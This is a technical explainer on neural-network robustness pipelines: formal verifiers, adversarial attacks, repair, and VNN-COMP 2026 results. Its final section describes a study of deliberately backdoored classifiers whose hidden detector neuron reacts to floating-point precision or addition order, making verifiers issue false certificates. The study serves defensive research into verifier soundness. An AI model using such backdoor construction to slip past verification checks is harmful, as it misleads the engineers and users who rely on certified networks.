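# Staged pipelines for neural-network robustness: formal verification, adversarial testing and repair

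## What the pipeline does and the ideas it rests on

A staged robustness pipeline tests whether small changes to an input can make a neural network answer wrongly, and repairs the network if they can. A formal verification stage first tries to prove that no allowed change alters the answer. If it cannot find a proof, an attack stage searches for a change that alters the answer. If the network turns out to be vulnerable, a repair stage modifies it.

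An engineer starts with a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a stop sign and decides how far each pixel value may move, say two steps up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The engineer then runs a verifier, a program that tries to determine mathematically whether any change within that limit can alter the classification. If the verifier proves that none can, the photograph needs no further work. If it finds an altered photograph that the network classifies as, for example, a speed limit sign, the network needs repair. If it runs out of time, the engineer turns to attacks, which are programs that search for a damaging change but cannot show that none exists. A successful attack also means the network needs repair. If every attack fails, that is some evidence of robustness but not a proof. Repair means retraining the network, editing its weights or adding a component to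 it. Earlier proofs apply only to the old network, so the checking then starts again.

Testing every altered version of a photograph is not feasible. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take five values, the number of possible versions has more than 2,100 digits.

### Perturbation sets, margins and local robustness

The altered stop sign is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly to make the network answer wrongly. Proving anything about such changes requires a precise definition of "slightly". This definition is given by the perturbation set, which contains every allowed version of an input. It is usually the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original, measured by the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ distance). If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 2/255, all of them can change at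 the same time, each by up to two steps of 1/255. Other measures include the sum of the sizes of the changes (ℓ1) and the straight-line distance (ℓ2). In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) also require the changed input to be valid, so a black pixel's value cannot fall below 0.

A perturbation set can be something other than a ball around the original input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly competition for verifiers, where one benchmark uses image classifiers for indoor robots whose camera may shift by a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses sentences. A language model turns each rewording of a sentence into a list of numbers, and the perturbation set is the smallest box that contains all these lists.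 A proof covers only the chosen set, so a proof about pixel values changing by two steps does not apply to a sign that hangs crooked. Tjeng and colleagues left open how to define a set of images that look the same to a person.

A classifier computes one score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If "stop" scores 7.1 and the runner-up, "speed limit", scores 5.3, the margin is 1.8. It shrinks as the runner-up catches up and turns negative once the answer is wrong. A network is locally robust at an input x when

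margin(x′) > 0 for every x′ with distance(x′, x) ≤ ε.

Robustness is local because it is defined around a single input. A network can be robust at one photograph and fragile at another, so researchers report the share of a test set on which it is robust.

The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin in the perturbation set is positive. Tjeng and colleagues equivalently require that no x′ in the set gives an incorrect class a higher score than the correct one. Proving robustness then means proving that a system of constraints has no solution. Any solution is a counterexample, an input in the perturbation set on which the network fails.

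### Three verdicts

A verification question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. It can end in three ways:

- **Proven:** the property holds on the whole perturbation set.
- **Refuted:** the verifier has found a counterexample.
- **Unresolved:** neither a proof nor a counterexample turned up within the budget.

At the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the 3,373 questions in the main track and refuted 1,182, according to Ladner and colleagues. The other 209, about 6%, received no correct verdict. The questions covered networks ranging from image classifiers to those that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the time limits were often short (116 seconds for each aircraft question), so the 6% figure applies to that competition and not to verification in general.

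Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a proof usually comes from a long computation, and anyone who relies on it has to trust the program that produced it. When tools disagreed, the organisers therefore required the tool that claimed a violation to produce a counterexample that worked.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Soundness alone is easy, since a program that always reported "unresolved" would be sound, but it is hard to be sound and still reach a verdict. Incomplete verifiers work with an approximation that contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set, and usually some that it cannot. If all of these outputs satisfy the property, the property holds. If some do not, the violation may come from the network or only from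 the approximation, so the question stays open. Complete verifiers reason about the exact set of outputs, which takes longer.

The difference shows in the competition results. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which runs one standard attack and then an incomplete proof method. It refuted 1,007 questions to the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 to the winner's 1,982. The organisers gave soundness heavy weight in the scoring. A correct verdict earned 10 points, an unresolved question earned none, and a wrong verdict lost 150.

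A complete verifier is guaranteed to resolve every question only if it has unlimited time. Under a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, it behaves like an incomplete verifier and resolves only a fraction of the questions, though its user can raise that fraction by waiting longer. An unresolved verdict is therefore not evidence that the network is either robust or fragile at that input.

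### From verdicts to accuracy figures

Counted over a test set, the verdicts give three figures that always stand in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proven locally robust. True robust accuracy is the share that is correctly classified and locally robust, whether or not this has been proven. Accuracy under attack is the share still classified correctly after the attacks that were tried.

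The left side of the inequality holds because a sound verifier certifies only robust inputs, while some robust inputs remain unresolved and are not counted. It can fail if the verifier is unsound. The right side holds because a successful attack produces a real counterexample, so every input it removes from the count was not robust. Attacks can miss counterexamples, however, so some fragile inputs stay in the count. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives this as the reason for wanting stronger attacks, which bring the upper figure closer to the true value.

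The middle figure is known only when a verifier settles every test input. Tjeng and colleagues achieved this for several networks that recognise handwritten digits. The four in the table share one design, and each had training meant to make it robust at the ε shown. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. The percentages are converted here from the published error rates.

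| ε (pixels from 0 to 1) | Certified accuracy, best earlier method | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

At ε = 0.1, either the attack or the earlier certificates would have given a usable estimate of the network's robustness. At ε = 0.4, the attack overstated it by almost 10 percentage points and the earlier certificates understated it by more than 13. These are small networks from the early years of the field, but they are useful examples because the exact values in the middle column make it possible to measure these errors.

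For larger networks, the true robust accuracy is usually known only as an interval. Ladner and colleagues list a network that correctly classifies 83.54% of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255 and 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% and ran out of time on 6.58%. If the verifier made no mistakes, the true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the network reached a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images timed out, so its true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

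Papers often use "robust accuracy" for accuracy measured under attack, even though they may define it as accuracy against all allowed perturbations. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) distinguishes the two by calling accuracy against a fixed set of attacks "empirical robust accuracy". It also proves that certified accuracy gives a lower bound on the expected accuracy against an adversary who stays within ε. Because this bound extends from a test set to future inputs, it needs an assumption about the data, roughly that inputs of different classes are not too close together.

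### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Verification, attacks and repair each have their own literature. In *On the Formal Evaluation of the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Khedher, Jmila and El-Yacoubi (2023) combine them in what they call the general pipeline of neural network robustness. They start from the problem that developers traditionally validate a network on a large number of sample inputs, while the space of possible inputs is practically infinite, so a network that does well on the samples may still fail in a new situation or under attack. The pipeline therefore tests the network against attacks, evaluates it formally, and applies defence techniques if it proves vulnerable.

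Khedher, Awadid and colleagues (2024) soon followed with an industrial version of the pipeline in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*. They recommend three stages to companies that want to examine their models and, if possible, obtain a formal guarantee. The four authors worked at the French research institutes SystemX and CEA, and the paper is part of Confiance.ai, a state-supported programme meant to give French industry grounds for trusting machine learning in safety-critical systems. In one of their examples, from network security, an attacker makes small changes to malicious traffic until the detection system classifies it as benign and lets it through.

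Under the paper's rules for moving between stages, the developer starts with formal evaluation, though elsewhere the paper advises starting with attacks. If the model is too complex or its inputs have too many dimensions for formal evaluation, the developer tests it against a set of attacks. If the model fails, the developer strengthens it with defences or adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). The paper sets no time limit after which a proof counts as infeasible, and no number or strength of attacks that a model must withstand. It also does not specify what to do if formal evaluation finds a counterexample, though repair is the obvious answer.

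It also describes the model as a whole, whereas a verifier checks local robustness one input at a time. For a test set of 10,000 images, the formal stage returns 10,000 verdicts, and an engineer can run the attacks on only the unresolved images. Repair cannot be done one input at a time, because changes to the weights apply to every input.

Most of the 2024 paper is a survey. It sorts verification methods into those that compute which outputs a set of inputs can reach, those that use optimisation to look for the worst violation, and those that search through cases, and it notes that the leading tools combine all three. It then describes attacks with and without access to the network's internals, and ends with a list of defences. Khedher and colleagues report no experiments and leave application to real industrial cases for future work. They also say that methods for time series, a common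 kind of industrial data, are not yet sufficiently advanced. Evidence on whether such a pipeline works therefore has to come from research on the separate stages.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too large to follow on paper. Tjeng and colleagues verified one with 107,496 units. A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two units is enough to show how the methods behave. Its margin is

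f = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is written ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Networks contain such functions because without some nonlinearity, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. The nonlinearity also makes verification hard, since each unit follows one formula for inputs below zero and another for inputs above it.

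The original input is (0, 0), where both units give 0 and the margin is 1. Each coordinate may move by up to ε in either direction, so the perturbation set is a square centered on the origin with sides of length 2ε. At (0.3, 0.1), the units give 0.4 and 0.2, and the margin falls to 0.4. At (−0.3, 0.1), both sums are negative, so both units give 0 and the margin is 1 again.

The true worst margin over the square is 1 − 2ε, so the input is robust for every ε below 0.5. The worst margin is 0.2 at ε = 0.4, zero at ε = 0.5, where the two classes tie, and −0.2 at ε = 0.6.

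## How a verifier proves or refutes robustness

At the yearly competition, a verifier receives a time limit and two files. One describes the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks. The other gives the set of inputs and the condition on the outputs in VNN-LIB, a small logical language. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, not the desired behaviour. For the two-input example network at ε = 0.4, it would contain these conditions:

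−0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4, −0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4, f ≤ 0.

A verifier returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if it proves robustness, and "sat" along with the counterexample if it finds one. To prove robustness for a classifier with ten classes, it has to rule out nine alternatives, one for each wrong class whose score could match or exceed that of the correct class.

The input set can cover a range of situations instead of surrounding a known example. For the networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, one property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500 whenever another aircraft is distant and much slower than one's own.

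A verifier proves robustness by computing a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Methods differ in how close the bound is to the smallest margin in the set and in how long they take.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method carries a range of possible values through the network, one range per neuron. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the rules. PyRAT is a verifier that the French research institute CEA has developed since 2019, and Augustin Lemesle also co-wrote the 2024 pipeline paper. Ranges combine as follows:

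[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

−[a, b] = [−b, −a]

ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

In the example network, the first neuron receives x1 + x2 and the second receives x1 − x2. With both coordinates in [−ε, ε], each neuron receives a value in [−2ε, 2ε] and outputs a value in [0, 2ε]. The margin is 1 minus the sum of the two outputs, so it lies in [1 − 4ε, 1]. At ε = 0.2 the lower end is 0.2, which proves robustness. At ε = 0.3 it is −0.2, so this bound doesn't show whether the network is robust.

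The calculation takes about twice as much work as running the network once, because each step produces a lower and an upper bound. However, interval arithmetic doesn't track where a value came from. Lemesle and colleagues illustrate this with x − x, which is always zero. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. The same thing happens in the example network. The first neuron reaches 2ε only at the corner (ε, ε) and the second only at (ε, −ε), but the interval bound adds the two maxima even though x2 can't be both ε and −ε.

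### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps a formula for each neuron instead of just a range. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with two outputs, y0 = 3s + 2t − 2 and y1 = s + 2t, where s and t each range from −1 to 1. Taken separately, y0 lies in [−7, 3] and y1 in [−3, 3], so the ranges don't show whether y0 can exceed y1. But the difference y0 − y1 is 2s − 2, which is never above zero. PyRAT therefore adds a layer to the end of the network that computes such differences before it checks any ranges.

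Formulas of this kind survive additions and multiplications by fixed weights, but ReLU breaks them. Suppose a neuron receives a value z between l and u. If l is at least zero, the output is simply z, and if u is at most zero, the output is 0. In both cases the formula stays exact. If l is below zero and u above it, the neuron is undecided, and the verifier replaces ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

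ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for l ≤ z ≤ u.

In the example, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the line is z/2 + ε. The two neurons together can then put out at most

(x1 + x2)/2 + ε + (x1 − x2)/2 + ε = x1 + 2ε.

The x2 terms cancel, which interval bounds do not capture. Since x1 is at most ε, the margin is at least 1 − 3ε. At ε = 0.3 this lower bound is 0.1, which proves robustness where interval bounds could not. At ε = 0.4 it is −0.2.

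A verifier also needs a line below the curve, for neurons whose output raises the margin. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. PyRAT's basic version reuses the slope of the upper line, which gives a band of constant width. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, improves α step by step and can stop at any time, because every α in the allowed range gives a valid bound.

The straight lines can also give a looser bound than plain intervals. At ε = 0.3, PyRAT's band puts the margin between 0.1 and 1.3, although the margin can never exceed 1. Intervals put it between −0.2 and 1. PyRAT runs intervals alongside its other methods by default and keeps the overlap, which here is 0.1 to 1.

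### Failed proofs and real counterexamples

The relaxed bound of −0.2 at ε = 0.4 is negative only because of the approximation. The bound reaches its minimum where x1 = 0.4, for example at (0.4, 0). There the upper line allows each neuron an output of 0.6, but each neuron in the real network outputs 0.4, so the real margin is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

At ε = 0.6 the relaxed bound is −0.8, and its minimum again lies on the right-hand edge of the square, for example at (0.6, 0). Running the network on this input gives outputs of 0.6 and 0.6 and a margin of −0.2, so this time the input is a real counterexample. The bound was negative in both cases, and only running the network on a concrete input showed which case had a real counterexample.

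PyRAT therefore tries random points and adversarial attacks before it starts its analysis. It can also refute a property by finding that the upper bound on the margin is negative on some part of the input set. For example, in the box with x1 between 0.55 and 0.6 and x2 between −0.01 and 0.01, both neurons output between 0.54 and 0.61, so the margin lies between −0.22 and −0.08 and every point is a counterexample. If neither approach succeeds and the lower bound is still negative, PyRAT returns "unknown".

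### Branch and bound

A verifier can resolve an "unknown" result by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Each case has narrower ranges, which makes the approximation tighter. A proof needs a positive bound in every case, but a single counterexample refutes the property.

One way to split is by neuron. If the verifier assumes that a neuron's input is negative, ReLU becomes 0, and if it assumes that the input is positive, ReLU becomes z. Either way that neuron needs no approximation. At ε = 0.4, splitting the first neuron gives two cases:

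- **Inactive (x1 + x2 ≤ 0).** The margin is 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). Since x1 − x2 is at most 0.8, the margin is at least 0.2, and the case is settled.
- **Active (x1 + x2 ≥ 0).** The first neuron puts out exactly x1 + x2, but the second still needs its upper line. The bound is 0.6 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2, which falls to −0.2 at (0.4, 0.4).

The verifier must also split the active case on the second neuron. If that neuron is inactive, the margin is 1 − (x1 + x2), which is at least 0.2. If it is active, the margin is 1 − 2x1, which is also at least 0.2. All three remaining cases have a positive bound, so the network is robust at ε = 0.4. The point (0.4, 0) has a margin of exactly 0.2, so the bound cannot be improved.

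The other way is to split the input set. PyRAT's algorithm keeps a list of unsettled boxes, analyses one at a time and splits it along a chosen coordinate if the result is unknown. In the example, splitting at x1 = 0 settles the left half. The right half gets a relaxed bound of about −0.07, slightly too low for a proof, but splitting it again at x1 = 0.2 settles both parts, with bounds of 0.28 and 0.04. The choice of coordinate matters, since splitting at x2 = 0 first would have settled neither half.

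Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. An image has thousands, and cutting each of 3,072 pixel values in two would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so k of them give at most 2ᵏ. The network is linear in each case, which makes neuron splitting complete for ReLU networks.

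In larger networks, assuming that a neuron is active also cuts away part of the input set, and a good bound must account for this. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to adjustable weights that bring such assumptions into the bound. PyRAT handles the linear constraints on its sets in a similar way. Any weight of zero or more gives a valid bound, so stopping the search for better weights early makes the bound looser but still sound.

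### Mixed-integer encoding

A verifier can also hand the entire question to a general-purpose optimiser as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an undecided neuron with input z between l and u and output a, the encoding adds one variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the constraints force a = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. If δ = 1, they force a = z and z ≥ 0, so it is active. The constraints therefore describe ReLU exactly. Decided neurons need no binary variable. The optimiser then minimises the margin, and the minimum is the true worst case. For the example at ε = 0.4, the program has two binary variables and a minimum margin of 0.2.

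Optimisers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on a then meet at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same line as in the linear relaxation. The optimiser therefore starts the example at −0.2 and reaches 0.2 by fixing the binary variables, again using branch and bound.

The starting bound depends heavily on how tight l and u are. Khedher and colleagues describe a version called Big-M that uses a single large constant M for every neuron. With M = 10, the starting bound for the example is −9.4 instead of −0.2. The optimiser reaches the same final answer but starts much further from it. The constraints printed in their paper also omit a ≥ 0, which many optimisers add by default. Without it, an inactive neuron could have a negative output.

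PyRAT has a comparable exact encoding, which so far scales only to small networks. α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks and uses its own relaxation to compute the program's bounds on each neuron.

On the example network, the methods give these lower bounds on the margin:

| ε | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Exact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Intervals prove it |
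| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Relaxation proves it |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Splitting proves it |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | (0.6, 0) refutes it |

### Trying cheap methods first

Intervals are enough at ε = 0.2, so running an exact method there would waste time. Many tools therefore work in stages. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact analysis.

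Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, studied a cascade built only from incomplete verifiers. It runs the verifier that needs the least computation first and moves on to a more computationally demanding one only if it has found no proof. One proof is enough because every verifier in the cascade is sound. The cascade therefore certifies every input that at least one of its members can certify, so its certified accuracy is at least as high as that of its best member.

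With N inputs, the total time is

N·T1 + N1·T2 + N2·T3 + …

where T1, T2 and so on are the verifiers' average times per input, N1 is the number of inputs left after one verifier and N2 the number left after two. Suppose three verifiers take a quarter, half and all of some unit of time, and the two cheaper ones each settle 40% of the inputs. The average cost is then 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.75, a saving of 25% compared with running the slowest verifier on everything.

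In their experiments, Maleki and colleagues combined a linear relaxation with semidefinite programming, a slower kind of optimisation. The semidefinite method starts from an exact description of ReLU, in which the input z and output a satisfy a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The products in the last equation make the problem hard. The method replaces them with independent unknowns, arranges these in a matrix and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a condition that real products always meet. This captures relations between neurons that the linear relaxation ignores. On a six-core processor, the method took about 35 minutes per wrong class, and an image of a digit has nine wrong classes.

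The most striking results come from a network with 500 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits, at ε = 0.25 with pixels from 0 to 1:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation alone | 14% | not reported |
| Semidefinite method alone | 22% | 156 |
| Cascade of the two | 36% | 134 |
| Cascade, semidefinite constraints added in steps | 36% | 177 |
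| Cascade, steps trimmed | 36% | 72 |

The jump from 22% to 36% is surprising. In principle, the tighter semidefinite method should certify every image that the looser linear one can, so adding the linear one should gain nothing. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge on some inputs, leaving them without a proof. This seems to have been a serious problem, since 14% and 22% add up to exactly 36%, so the semidefinite method must have missed every image that the linear one certified. A PGD attack succeeded on 58% of the images, so the true robust accuracy lies between 36% and 42%.

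Most of the time saved came from trimming the semidefinite method rather than from the cascade. The stepwise version starts with some constraints removed and restores them only if the proof fails. For one image of an 8, the loosest version guaranteed a margin over the class "2" of only −0.04, while the full version guaranteed 0.18. At ε = 0.25, the loosest version certified no images, so running it only added time, and the stepwise cascade took longer than the semidefinite method alone. The trimmed version skips constraints that barely tighten the bound. Judging by the running times, it left out the full version here, which certified no more images than the intermediate version but took more than twice as long.

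These times equal the semidefinite method's average time multiplied by the share of images that the linear method left over. This assumes that the linear method takes no time and that the leftover images take no longer than average. The percentages are all even numbers, which suggests a sample of only 50 images. The comparison is with a very slow method, and the tests did not include α,β-CROWN or another leading competition tool.

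The way a network was trained affects which verifier works on it. At ε = 0.1, the linear relaxation certified 42% of images for the network in the table, which was trained with a semidefinite method, but 82% for a network of the same design trained with a linear relaxation. The semidefinite method certified 88% for both. Someone using only the linear relaxation to verify them would have concluded that the first network was far less robust than the second.

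### The tools in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition gives the best public comparison of verifiers. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The organisers ran them on cloud machines of equal cost, and 10 of the 13 used a machine with a graphics processor. The questions come in groups called benchmarks, each built around a task or a family of networks. The rules cap the total time for a benchmark at six hours. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools that finish in time earn no bonus for speed.

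The main track, called the regular track, had 24 benchmarks and therefore a maximum score of 2,400:

| Place | Tool | Score | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
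| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 |

A tool's ranking depends partly on how many benchmarks it can handle. Bright solved more questions than NNV and CORA but finished behind both because it supports only certain ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks. Some tools also lost many points for wrong answers, especially Agate, where a late bug corrupted the counterexamples.

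α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops it. The tool combines the methods described above: linear relaxation with adjustable slopes, splitting by neuron, and mixed-integer programs for smaller networks. It adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that remove impossible combinations of neuron values, and it runs the bound calculations on a graphics processor. It also accepts many kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind today's language models.

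*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reports that PyRAT finished third, as it had the year before. On a CPU, PyRAT rounds every result outward so that rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof, but it loses this protection on a GPU. For 2026, its team added support for properties that involve several networks at once.

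The newcomer Vibecheck came within 66 points of the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck uses much the same methods as α,β-CROWN, including a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

When researchers first posed the 186 questions in the benchmark of aircraft networks, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 within the 116-second limit.

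### What a solved instance covers

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions, or 94% of the regular track, but an engineer who brings a new network cannot expect a verdict on 94% of its inputs. Almost a third of the questions came from a single benchmark, whose sentence classifiers have 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, and the winner solved all 1,080 of them. Without this benchmark, its share falls to 91%. On 60 questions about image classifiers trained to be provably robust, it solved 38. Konstantin Kaulen had deliberately included hard cases in that set, so 63% is not typical either.

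Proposers also adapt networks so that verifiers can handle them. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have only two and three layers, and the object detector has a much smaller core than the original YOLOv2. One benchmark comes from databases, where a tree of small networks predicts where a record is stored. Verifiers could not easily handle the step that chooses between the networks, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree.

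The selection of questions can also make a benchmark harder. For one set of image classifiers, the proposers removed every image that a basic linear relaxation could prove robust. The winner solved 80% of the remaining questions and would presumably have solved a larger share without this selection. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed the images that were easy to prove robust and most of those on which an attack succeeded.

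A benchmark counts in the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. The teams can also tune their tools to the benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues note that in 2025 the teams set their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, but already knew the kinds of network involved. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in 2026, runs without such tuning. Ladner and colleagues include less tuning among their ideas for future competitions. An engineer with an unfamiliar network has no expert-prepared settings for it, and may first have to check whether the verifier can read the network.

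## When a verifier's verdict is wrong

Even when a verification method is sound in theory, the program that implements it can issue a false certificate. The program runs with limited precision, so rounding can cause errors, and it may also contain ordinary programming mistakes. The network file it analyses may also differ from the copy that runs in the car or aircraft. A false certificate is more dangerous than a false counterexample because the pipeline does no further work on an input once a verifier has declared it proven, whereas a single run of the network exposes a false counterexample.

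### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with 24 significant binary digits in single precision (32 bits) and 53 in double precision (64 bits), and round the result of each operation to fit. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero. If this sum were the lower bound on a margin, the verifier would report a proof because the computed bound is positive, even though the exact bound of zero allows a tie.

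Outward rounding, which PyRAT applies on a CPU, prevents this. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the computed range always contains the exact one. This makes the ranges slightly wider, and PyRAT gives up the speed of a GPU to do it. PyRAT's team entered the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU, so some of its results there may not have used outward rounding.

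Verifiers that pass the problem to a general-purpose optimiser also depend on its numerical shortcuts, which can cause errors. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network to trigger these errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tested several verifiers on that network. MIPVerify (the tool of Tjeng and colleagues), MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation in some form, gave wrong verdicts, but DeepPoly and DeepZ, which only propagate bounds, did not.

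### A deployed network that computes differently

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, with 2²⁴ = 16,777,216:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

In single precision, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ has no effect. Double precision gives 1 in both orders.

This can break a correct proof. Suppose someone adds two constants to the example network that cancel on paper:

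f = 2²⁴ + 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2²⁴.

The function is the same as before, so its worst margin at ε = 0.4 is still 0.2. At (0.4, 0.4), the two units output 0.8 and 0. A computer working from left to right in single precision rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, then rounds 2²⁴ − 0.8 to 2²⁴ − 1, and ends with a margin of −1. The deployed network gives the wrong answer at a point the proof covers, although the proof contains no mistake. Without the two constants, the rounding errors would be around 10⁻⁷, far too small to make a margin of 0.2 negative.

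Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds are correct for the network as a mathematical function, from practical soundness, where they are correct for every result that the deployed network can produce. Using exact arithmetic does not make a verifier practically sound, because it would still be analysing the mathematical function.

To test this, they took a network that recognises handwritten digits, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and added a detector neuron. Its weights form a sum like the ones above, so its output depends on how the computer carries out the addition. That output switches the rest of the network between normal and wrong answers. The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is triggered here by the computing environment rather than the input. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the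 backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active.

Szász and colleagues built five such networks. Two react to precision, one to 32-bit and the other to 64-bit arithmetic. The other three, called Order1 to Order3, react to the order of additions, and each is harder for a verifier to handle than the one before. The researchers ran these three in eight environments that differed in software library, processor and batch size (the number of images processed together). Order1 failed in five. With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11% for one image at a time and 98.11% for batches of ten. Order2 failed in one environment and Order3 in none.

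They then gave the networks to eight verifiers, with 100 digit images each. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images:

| Verifiers | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | failed | passed | passed | failed |

The detector in Order3 adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the huge number comes first, every 1 disappears in rounding and the total is 0, which activates the backdoor. A verifier that adds from left to right computes a range around 512, so its analysis does not cover the network's behavior at 0. No tested environment used the harmful order, so this failure remains hypothetical. The precision failure is more worrying in practice, because running the network in single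 instead of double precision was enough to trigger it.

All five networks were sabotaged, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights as large as 2²⁴. The results therefore matter most to a company that does not fully trust its network's supplier. In an ordinary network, the differences between the two environments should matter mainly when the margin is close to zero. An engineer can allow for them by accepting a proof only if the lower bound on the margin clearly exceeds any discrepancy seen.

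A stricter solution is to compute the bounds in the same order, precision and rounding mode as the deployed network. For the altered example network at (0.4, 0.4), interval arithmetic with outward rounding then gives [−1, 2], which contains both the exact margin of 0.2 and the deployed margin of −1. If the verifier cancels the two constants first, it gets a narrow range around 0.2 and misses the failure.

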